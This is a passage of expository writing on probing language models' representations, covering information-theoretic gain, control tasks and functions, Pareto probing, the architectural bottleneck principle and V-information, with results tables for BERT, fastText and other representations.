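Nikolaou and colleagues then built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the vectors of all its tokens at one layer. It tries vocabulary items in the first position until the network produces the right vector, keeps that item and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. They conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. But SIPIT runs the network to check each guess, while an ordinary probe learns only from vectors and labelled examples.

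This theorem doesn't cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only model. Even for GPT models, it doesn't fully support Pimentel and colleagues' assumption that every token's vector is unique. In a GPT model, "love" has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", because the network has not yet processed the later words. "Love" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second, so this vector contains less information about its tag than the sentence does. Only the whole list of vectors, or the last one, can identify the text.

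The other gap is numerical precision, which Pimentel and colleagues explicitly ignore. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions among sampled prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits caused a few collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, not the activations.

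Two other papers support narrower versions of the assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that it almost surely holds for transformers with random starting weights, again assuming unlimited precision. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible for inputs made of real tokens but not for arbitrary input vectors. Pimentel and colleagues need invertibility only for real tokens. The assumption is therefore plausible for BERT's upper layers, although none of these papers proves it for a trained BERT.

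### Control functions and gain

Since nearly all the information in a sentence survives, Pimentel and colleagues wanted a baseline. A control function *c* removes some information from the representation, and the gain is what the full representation adds:

gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*)) = *H*(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

The gain can't be negative, because of the data-processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information *I*(*T*; *R* | *c*(*R*)), which is the information *R* adds about the label when *c*(*R*) is already known.

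Their control functions keep only the word type. In principle, the function works out from BERT's vector which word it belongs to, and then returns a fixed vector for that word. In practice, the researcher already knows the word and can look up its vector directly. With a unique vector for every token and perfect probes, the gain is

*I*(*T*; *S* | *W*),

where *W* is the word type. This is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag once the word is known. It would be high for "love" and "blind", which can be several parts of speech, and near zero for "greed". Pimentel and colleagues accept that this measures a fact about English and reveals nothing about BERT.

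Real probes are imperfect, so they estimate the gain by subtracting one cross-entropy from another. If KL_R is the error of the probe on the full representation and KL_c the error of the probe on the control, then

true gain = estimated gain + KL_R − KL_c.

The estimated gain is too low if the probe on BERT has the larger error, and too high if the probe on the control does. Each probe's cross-entropy gives a valid bound on mutual information, but McAllester and Stratos had pointed out that a difference between two cross-entropies is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

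### Results in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues applied this method to multilingual BERT. They used annotated text in eleven languages, with training sets ranging from about 3,000 words in Marathi to 1.2 million in Czech. The probes were MLPs, with depth, width and dropout chosen by random search. One control used fastText vectors trained on the language being probed. Another used one-hot vectors, so the probe had to learn everything about a word from the labelled data.

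The table gives the uncertainty about the part-of-speech tag in bits, first without any representation and then with BERT or fastText. The last two columns give the estimated gain of BERT over fastText and, in brackets, that gain as a percentage of the tag's entropy.

| Language | Tag entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Gain: tags | Gain: dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
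| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
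| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

In English, fastText alone reduces the uncertainty about a part-of-speech tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT reduces it to 0.23. BERT's estimated gain on tags is positive in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed for tagging lies in the word itself, which makes tagging a poor test of contextual representations. Dependency labels depend more on context, and BERT's estimated gain on them is positive in every language.

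Pimentel et al. describe the largest gain, 12.2 per cent for English dependency labels, as BERT containing at most 12 per cent more information than the fastText control. But that percentage is a share of the label's entropy, which is 4.48 bits. Uncertainty about the label is 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 with BERT, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains with fastText. The difference in probe accuracy also looks large, at 91 per cent with BERT and 78 per cent with fastText.

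Accuracy leads to much the same conclusions as gain throughout this experiment. On dependency labels, BERT's probes are more accurate than fastText's in all eleven languages. On tags, wherever the rounded accuracies differ, the representation with the higher accuracy also has the lower cross-entropy. The information-theoretic framework affected how Pimentel and colleagues interpreted the comparison more than which representation performed better.

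### How an estimated gain can be negative

The true gain can't be negative, so the six negative estimates must come from error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, which left the probes on BERT with larger KL errors than the probes on fastText.

Pimentel et al. estimate a gain of −0.13 bits for Turkish. If the true gain is zero or more, the BERT probe's KL error is at least 0.13 bits, ignoring sampling error. That is over a third of the probe's cross-entropy of 0.36 bits and almost as large as the estimated English gain of 0.16 bits.

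The amount of labelled data doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The estimate is negative for Finnish, which has about 163,000 training words, but positive for Marathi, which has about 3,000. The fastText vectors may have had an advantage in some languages because they came from single-language models and used the character sequences inside words, though Pimentel and colleagues did not test this.

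The two controls provide stronger evidence of the problem. A one-hot vector identifies the word type, and so does a fastText vector unless two words happen to share one. The true gain of BERT over either should therefore be the same. The estimates for part-of-speech tags are very different:

| Language | Estimated gain over fastText | Estimated gain over one-hot vectors |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 |
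| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 |

The one-hot probes can only guess on words missing from their training data, while the fastText probes can use a word's similarity to others. This difference affects how much a probe can learn from a limited number of labels, not how much information the vectors contain. The estimated gains largely reflect what the probes can learn from those labels.

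Other figures in the paper allow a rough check on the true gain for English tags. Pimentel and colleagues used counts of how often each word takes each tag to estimate that 0.26 bits of uncertainty remain once the word is known. They warn that this method tends to underestimate. The bound above implies that the fastText probe's 0.39 bits is an overestimate. The uncertainty that remains with BERT is between zero and 0.23 bits. The true gain could therefore be anything from about 0.03 to 0.39 bits, compared with the reported 0.16.

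Pimentel and colleagues recognised that their experiments pointed to something mutual information leaves out. They called on researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, but did not attempt this themselves. They argued that counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because a wide enough MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. They suggested that a better representation is one from which a probe can learn easily, and cited Voita and Titov's work on description length. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) took the goal of probing to be measuring how much information a probe can extract, relative to a chosen family of probes.

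### Two causes of a low loss

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's original question. They rearranged the same identity to read

*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

The entropy of the label is fixed, so a probe's loss can be low because the mutual information is high or because the KL error is low. Zhu and Rudzicz identify high mutual information with a representation that is rich in information, and low KL error with a probe that has learned the task. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy is still valid.

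The equation is correct, but it supports them only when someone compares two losses. Suppose the label has an entropy of 1 bit:

| Representation | Mutual information | KL error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The probe on A has the lower loss although B contains more information, so Zhu and Rudzicz are right that ranking representations by loss can give the wrong order. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a single loss gives a lower bound on mutual information. Since the KL error can't be negative, a loss of 0.35 bits guarantees at least 0.65 bits of mutual information, however the probe achieved it.

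The KL term measures how accurate the probe's probabilities are, not how much the probe had to learn to get them right, so it is also a poor measure of whether "the probe learned the task". A small linear probe can have almost no KL error if the network has already sorted words into parts of speech, but so can a huge probe that has memorised the tag of every word. The equation doesn't distinguish between these two cases, which Hewitt and Liang wanted to tell apart.

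### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and Pimentel and colleagues' control functions are equivalent. To compare them, they measured both in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. If *C* is the control label, the cross-entropy on the control task minus that on the real task is

*H*(*C*) − *H*(*T*) − *I*(*C*; *R*) + *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL_control − KL_real.

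Zhu and Rudzicz treat the two entropies as constants. They also assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, which makes *I*(*C*; *R*) zero. This leaves three terms: *I*(*T*; *R*), a constant, and a difference between two KL errors. The estimated gain has an error of the same form. In their appendix, they also assume that the control function's output is independent of the real labels, and show that the two errors then differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

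Neither assumption fits the methods they compare. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a fixed random label so that a probe could learn it. If a vector identifies its word, it also determines the control label, so *I*(*C*; *R*) equals *H*(*C*), its largest possible value, rather than zero. A perfect probe would have no loss on the control task. The difference between the losses would then be −*H*(*T* | *R*), which is zero or negative. But the quantity it should estimate, *I*(*T*; *R*), is at least 3.38 bits for English tags and BERT.

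Experiments confirm that the independence assumption fails. The probes of Hewitt and Liang and of Li and colleagues predicted the control tags far better than chance, which would be impossible if the tags were independent of the vectors.

The second assumption is just as clearly false. The control functions in Pimentel et al. keep the word type, and in English the fastText control removes 3.22 of the 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag.

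Zhu and Rudzicz's proof does hold for controls that are pure noise. But a perfect probe's loss on such controls would be the same for every representation, *H*(*C*) on the control task and *H*(*T*) with the control function, so subtracting it from the real loss can't change how representations rank. Such controls could only measure how badly an imperfect probe overfits to noise, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control task tests memorisation of words and Pimentel and colleagues' control function tests the value of context.

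Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the agreement empirically. They trained MLP probes on multilingual BERT to predict part-of-speech tags in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings. They ranked the settings by selectivity and by gain, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For comparison, they calculated how well each method's ranking based on accuracy agrees with its ranking based on cross-entropy.

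| Language | Selectivity and gain | Control task: accuracy and cross-entropy | Control function: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Pimentel et al. report that selectivity and gain "highly agree", because the correlations in the first column are about as high as those in the other two. But all of the correlations are close to zero, so a researcher who picked a probe by selectivity would learn almost nothing about how it ranked by gain. The other two columns don't support the claim, since they show only that accuracy and cross-entropy disagree just as much.

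The two measures in the first column also differ in both unit and type of control. Selectivity uses accuracy and a control task, while gain uses cross-entropy and a control function. A fairer test would have correlated the two kinds of control in the same unit, but Zhu and Rudzicz did not report that correlation.

Their plots do show some agreement on practical advice. By both criteria, a little weight decay helped, and probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better on BERT than linear probes or larger MLPs. This result qualifies the claim that bigger probes are better, because with limited labelled data, the probe that gives the best estimate of mutual information may be quite small.

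## Plotting accuracy against complexity: Pareto probing, 2020

Tiago Pimentel, Adina Williams and Ryan Cotterell were among the researchers who had recommended using the most accurate probe, whatever its size. Within months, they revised that advice in *Pareto Probing*, written with Naomi Saphra of the University of Edinburgh. The paper argues that researchers should report accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone leads to absurd conclusions.

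### Why neither quantity is enough alone

The earlier theorem about BERT and the sentence is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, because it implies that the best possible probe would show only how well a tagger can do on the sentence.

Judging representations only by how well simple probes perform also fails, because a very simple probe can't use much beyond the word's identity, which is trivially easy to read from a one-hot vector. Pimentel and colleagues found that one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy in every language they tested when they restricted linear probes most tightly. By that measure alone, one-hot vectors would appear to contain more grammatical information than BERT, even though they only identify vocabulary items. An earlier study found that BERT outperformed ELMo at every level of probe complexity it tested, but it didn't include one-hot vectors as a baseline.

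### The Pareto frontier and its hypervolume

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto frontier is the set of these probes. Plotted with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, the frontier shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity.

The Pareto hypervolume is the area under this frontier, drawn as a staircase. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and a representation has three Pareto-optimal probes, with complexities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and accuracies of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.88.

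| Complexity allowed | Best accuracy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | no probe | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.210 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| Total | – | 0.723 |

A fourth probe with a complexity of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.80 would not be on the Pareto frontier, because the probe with a complexity of 0.4 is both simpler and more accurate.

Very different frontiers can have the same hypervolume. A representation with a single probe, at a complexity of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.904, would also score 0.723. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve.

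The score also depends on where the complexity scale ends. Suppose the scale above really runs to 400, so that the three probes have complexities of 40, 160 and 360. A rival representation has one probe, with a complexity of 20 and an accuracy of 0.80. The rival scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.72. If the scale ran to 800, the rival would score lower, at 0.78 to 0.80, because a longer scale gives more weight to the accuracy of complex probes. This matters for any complexity measure with no natural maximum.

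### Three measures of complexity

For linear probes, Pimentel and colleagues used two measures of the weight matrix *W*, which has a row for each label and a column for each number in the representation. Both depend on the matrix's singular values, σᵢ, which measure how much *W* scales the representation along different directions.

The **rank** is the number of singular values that aren't zero. A probe of rank 3 reduces each vector to three numbers and computes the scores of all the labels from them. The **nuclear norm** is the sum of the singular values:

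‖*W*‖₊ = Σ σᵢ(*W*).

To vary it, they trained probes to minimise

cross-entropy loss + λ‖*W*‖₊,

where a larger λ produces a smaller norm. The two measures can disagree. A matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 0.1 has a rank of 3 and a norm of 4.1, while one with singular values of 10, 0 and 0 has a rank of 1 and a norm of 10.

Pimentel and colleagues had objected that description length depends on the choice of prior. The nuclear norm has a similar weakness because it depends on the representation's scale. Dividing every number in a representation by ten would multiply the norm of an equivalent probe by ten without changing the probe's rank.

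The third measure also works for MLPs. "Pareto Probing" trains each probe a second time after shuffling the labels, and takes its accuracy on those training examples as its complexity. Unlike in a control task, two tokens of "love" can have different labels, and accuracy is measured on the training set rather than on new sentences. The measure therefore tests whether a probe can memorise individual examples, not just one label for each word.

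In a variant, they shuffled the words as well as the labels before running the network. In English parsing, probes memorised much less from these scrambled sentences, so their ability to memorise evidently depended partly on patterns in real text.

A probe's measured complexity also depends on the representation. FastText gives both tokens of "love" the same vector, so no probe can label one a noun and the other an adverb. A probe on BERT can, because the vectors differ. An MLP can therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText, which lowers BERT's hypervolume.

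### Tags and dependency labels in five languages

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText and one-hot vectors in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. They also gave each word type a fixed random vector as a baseline. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 probes with up to five hidden layers. Half of the linear probes had a nuclear-norm penalty, and the other half had a limit on rank.

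The table gives the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tags.

| Complexity measure | Representation | English | Basque | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | BERT | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Nuclear norm | fastText | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Nuclear norm | One-hot | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Nuclear norm | Random | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
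| Rank | BERT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rank | fastText | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Rank | One-hot | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Rank | Random | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Shuffled labels | BERT | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Shuffled labels | fastText | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled labels | One-hot | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
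| Shuffled labels | Random | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

When complexity is measured by nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but one-hot vectors alone had a slightly smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages. In English, one-hot vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was best for complex ones.

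The result also depends on the measure. By rank, BERT beats fastText in Basque and Finnish. The same representation wins by all three measures only in English (BERT) and Turkish (fastText).

The success of one-hot vectors with simple probes may be partly due to the set-up. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other representations fixed but let training adjust the vectors they call one-hot. The probe could therefore learn a convenient vector for each word, while the penalty in their formula covers only *W*. The random vectors identify words just as well but stay fixed, and their hypervolumes are much smaller when complexity is measured by nuclear norm or rank. When it is measured with shuffled labels, which also captures what the adjustable vectors can memorise, random vectors equal or beat one-hot vectors in every language. A very simple probe does benefit from easy access to the word's identity,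 but these figures probably exaggerate how simple the one-hot probes are.

Pimentel and colleagues attributed BERT's poor results to the tasks. A lookup table like Zhang and Bowman's scored between 72 per cent in Marathi and 87 per cent in Finnish. For dependency labels, a similar table of word pairs scored between 58 and 68 per cent. Simple probes did almost as well as complex ones on both tasks, so the frontiers were nearly flat. The team called such tasks "toyish" and proposed full dependency parsing instead.

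### Full dependency parsing

In parsing, unlike dependency labelling, the probe has to find every word's head, and the right answer depends on the rest of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues removed the LSTM from a standard parser so that it couldn't itself combine information from different words before scoring the links. Each vector goes through two MLPs, one for the word as a head and one for the word as a dependent. The parser then scores each possible head by applying much the same bilinear formula as Hewitt and Liang's edge probe to the MLPs' outputs. Accuracy is the share of words with the right head. For the shuffled-label measure, they assign heads at random within each sentence.

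On this task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. In the table, BERT leads fastText on all three tasks, with complexity measured using shuffled labels.

| Task | English | Basque | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Dependency labels | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Full parsing | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

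BERT's lead is larger for parsing than for dependency labels in four languages, though only slightly in Turkish. In Marathi, BERT trails fastText by 0.25 to 0.27, an exception Pimentel and colleagues do not discuss. Marathi had by far the least training data, and a small set of labels is easier to memorise and harder to learn from. For Marathi tags, BERT also trails by this measure but leads by nuclear norm and rank, so the result may come from the method rather than from BERT.

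In English, fastText hardly beat the random vectors, which scored 0.39. Parsing therefore separates contextual representations from the rest more clearly than it separates good word vectors from random ones. It also doesn't remove the problem with simplicity, since one-hot vectors were again the best with the most tightly restricted linear probes.

### Whether harder tasks are better

The results support the call for harder tasks if the purpose is to see what context adds, but they don't show that easy tasks are uninformative. BERT's lead on English dependency labels was already 0.11, so the criticism applies mainly to tags.

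Even fastText's better results on tags may reveal something about the representations. Immer and colleagues, who let each representation use the probe that suited it best, also found fastText ahead of BERT on every word-level task in Turkish. They attribute this to Turkish grammar, which builds words from strings of suffixes, and to fastText's use of the character sequences inside words. If they are right, the result is unsurprising, because fastText makes some grammatical information easier to extract.

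Harder tasks also give probes more ways to succeed without using the property being tested. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two kinds of tree probe on ordinary English and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the real ones but the grammar stayed the same. The share of grammatical links between words that one probe found fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, so it had relied partly on what words mean. With this probe, BERT still beat a fastText baseline by 20.4 points. With the other probe, GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the probes had never seen invented words in training, which could explain some of the drop.

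The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of task. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared a well-known tree probe with an ordinary parser that had the same number of parameters. The parser found more of the correct links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 points in English, but the probe did better on a second metric.

An average over whole sentences can also hide failures on the difficult links. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained tree probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2 and BERT-large. In simple sentences, putting a few adverbs between the subject and its verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse". Most links in the training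 data join adjacent words, so a probe can get many right by favouring neighbours. Even so, the probes clearly beat two baselines, one using only the distance between words and the other using the raw activations. The failures support testing specific constructions rather than only adopting a harder task and reporting one score.

### Which kind of complexity?

A Pareto frontier shows the trade-off between accuracy and complexity but doesn't determine how to measure complexity, which Pimentel and colleagues call "a very open problem." They distinguish measures that describe a family of probes from measures that describe one trained probe. They also distinguish capacity, meaning the functions a probe could represent, from bias, meaning the functions that training tends to produce.

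A limit on rank reduces the capacity of a family of probes because it excludes some matrices. A nuclear-norm penalty excludes none but steers training towards matrices with a small norm, so it changes the bias. The norm itself is a property of one trained probe. Accuracy on shuffled labels estimates the capacity of a family, but only for the kind of data used. Rademacher complexity, a measure from learning theory, also depends on the data, since it measures how well a family can fit random labels on real inputs. The VC dimension does not, because it is the largest number of inputs, chosen to suit the family, on which the family can fit every possible labelling.

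A simpler probe isn't necessarily less accurate. Pimentel and colleagues expected any penalty on their linear probes to reduce test accuracy, because the probes had few inputs and plenty of training data. Immer and colleagues found the opposite on German part-of-speech tags, where a linear probe on BERT overfitted unless they penalised its weights. In such cases, the simpler probe can be more accurate, and the frontier then excludes the larger one.

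In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) measured complexity in bits so that they could compare an MLP with a subnetwork probe. They searched for a set of BERT's own weights to switch off so that the remaining network performed the task, rather than adding a hidden layer. Each switch counts as one bit, and they assumed between 1 and 32 bits for each MLP weight. The table gives their scores in per cent (accuracy for tags and parsing, and F1, which combines precision and recall, for names).

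| Task | Pretrained BERT: subnetwork | Pretrained BERT: MLP | Random BERT: subnetwork | Random BERT: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork was more accurate than the MLP at every complexity, even when each MLP weight was counted as only one bit. Cao and colleagues also conclude that the subnetwork learns less by itself because it scores lower on random networks, though it does so only for parsing and names, not for tags. On tags and parsing, the subnetwork did well with only 72 switches, one for each large weight matrix in BERT. These 72 bits don't include the final classifier, which the researchers trained with both kinds of probe. The comparison is therefore fair, but the whole probe is much more complex than 72 bits.

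Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the right measure from a principle. They proved that, under mild conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer vectors that differ only by a shift and an invertible linear transformation. They argued that a family of probes should be able to make the same predictions after any such change, because the change doesn't affect the information. If adding or rescaling probes must also keep them in the family, the only families of limited size that meet this requirement are polynomials up to a fixed degree, which is 1 for linear probes.

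By this standard, rank is a better measure than the nuclear norm, since an invertible transformation can change the norm but not the rank. Degree is a coarse measure of complexity, because for vectors of 768 numbers a linear probe has 769 coefficients per label and an unrestricted quadratic one has 296,065. Lee and Kondor used a smaller quadratic probe, which beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points of AUROC on a grammatical agreement task in Pythia models. Their proof covers only the final layer, but many probing studies examine earlier layers.

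The choice of labels can also change how complex a property seems. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, yet the two would score very differently on a measure of probe complexity.

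Researchers haven't settled on one measure. Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes where possible, comparing them with probes on random representations, and considering description length. If only an MLP succeeds, they recommend extra checks before claiming that the network encodes a property.

### The architectural bottleneck principle

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), Pimentel, Cotterell and two colleagues proposed matching a probe's power to that of the network component being studied. To find out how much information a component could extract from its input, they argued that researchers should train a probe with exactly the same form as that component. If the network's last layer is linear, for example, the probe for that layer should be linear too. *Mechanistic?* (2024) compares the idea to the logit lens, a now common technique that applies a language model's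 own output layer to the vectors of earlier layers.

They tested the principle on attention heads, the only components of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head scores each pair of words as

αᵢⱼ = (*Kr*ᵢ)ᵀ*Qr*ⱼ,

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the words' vectors and *K* and *Q* are matrices. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The probe has the same form and size as one of the network's heads, but its *K* and *Q* start at random and learn to predict grammatical links. To get the probability of a whole tree, the researchers multiplied the weights of its links and divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees. A theorem from graph theory gives this sum without listing the trees.

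An average English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree, based on a larger probe. The table shows how much of this information the attention probe could extract from each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The probe failed on an untrained network with BERT's architecture, and the results were similar in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. When the researchers forced *K* and *Q* to be the same matrix, as in earlier tree probes, the best result in English was only about 23 bits. Real attention heads don't have this restriction, so those earlier probes probably underestimated what a head could extract.

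This gives a reason for choosing one level of complexity instead of plotting them all, but the researcher still has to choose the component. A layer of BERT has several heads and a feed-forward network, which together might extract more than one head can. The result is also only an upper limit on what a head actually extracts. When the researchers put the attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula, no head came close to producing a grammatical tree. The heads might each follow different kinds of link, but the experiment didn't test whether BERT uses the trees.

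## Information that a limited reader can use: V-information and conditional probing, 2020-2021

Suppose someone encrypts a document with a fixed key. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text, because each version determines the other. A reader with unlimited computing power could break the code and learn the topic, but a reader with an ordinary computer and no key would learn nothing about it.

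Mutual information does not capture this difference, or the difference between BERT's vectors and the sentence they come from. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used encrypted messages to argue for a measure that depends on what the reader can compute. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to probing and extended it to measure what a representation adds to a baseline.

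### V-entropy and V-information

V is the family of functions that a reader may use to turn a representation into probabilities for a label. In probing, it is a family of probes, such as all linear probes. The V-entropy of a label *T* given a representation *R* is the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach or approach:

*H*_V(*T* | *R*) = min over *q* in V of −E[log₂ *q*(*t* | *r*)].

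*H*_V(*T*) is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without seeing the representation. V-information is the difference:

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) = *H*_V(*T*) − *H*_V(*T* | *R*).

Xu and colleagues impose one condition on V, optional ignorance, which requires that the reader be free to ignore the input. A linear probe ignores the input when its weights are zero. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative.

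If V contains every possible function, these definitions reduce to Shannon's. The family then includes a probe that gives the true probabilities. That probe has no KL error, so *H*_V(*T* | *R*) equals *H*(*T* | *R*) and V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, even the best probe may have some KL error.

Pimentel and colleagues had treated that error as a flaw in the measurement that a better probe would reduce. Under V-information, the error of the best linear probe is part of the result, because it reflects information that is present but no linear probe can extract.

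Xu and colleagues also proved that V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information if V is simple enough. Suppose every log-probability lies between −*B* and *B*. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from *N* examples is then wrong by at most

4 × (Rademacher complexity) + 2*B* √(2 ln(1/δ) / *N*).

With 100,000 examples, *B* = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.077 nats, or 0.11 bits. The guarantee is useful for detecting large effects, but many differences between layers in probing studies are only a few hundredths of a bit.

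### How computation can create usable information

The data-processing inequality assumes a reader who can compute any function of *R*. A limited reader can't, so the inequality fails for V-information.

Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits and the label indicates whether they differ. A linear probe can extract none of the label's 1 bit of information, since no weighted sum of the two bits separates the cases. If the next layer stores whether the bits differ, a linear probe on that layer can extract the whole bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit at both layers, and an MLP can extract all of it from either, so whether the second layer has created usable information depends on which probes V includes.

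Decryption has the same effect for a reader who can analyse ordinary text but can't break codes. Xu and colleagues argue that this is also why learned features help in image recognition, even though the features can't contain more information about the label than the pixels do.

V-information also depends on direction, as the arrow in the notation indicates. For example, two large primes are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. The primes may therefore contain much more usable information about the product than the product does about them.

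### Conditional probing

To find out what a network adds, researchers often train one probe on the representation and another on a baseline *B*, such as the network's input layer, and subtract the second score from the first. In bits, this estimates

*I*_V(*R* → *T*) − *I*_V(*B* → *T*).

The result can be misleading if the representation and the baseline contain different parts of the label. Suppose the label consists of three independent fair bits, the baseline contains the first two, and the representation contains the third.

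| Input to the probe | Bits extracted |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 |
| Representation | 1 |
| Baseline and representation together | 3 |

Subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, although the representation contains a bit that the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing, which gives 3 − 2 = +1 bit. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation joined end to end. They train the other on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, which keeps the input the same size. The difference estimates

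*I*_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = *H*_V(*T* | *B*) − *H*_V(*T* | *B*, *R*).

The representation no longer loses credit for lacking what the baseline already provides.

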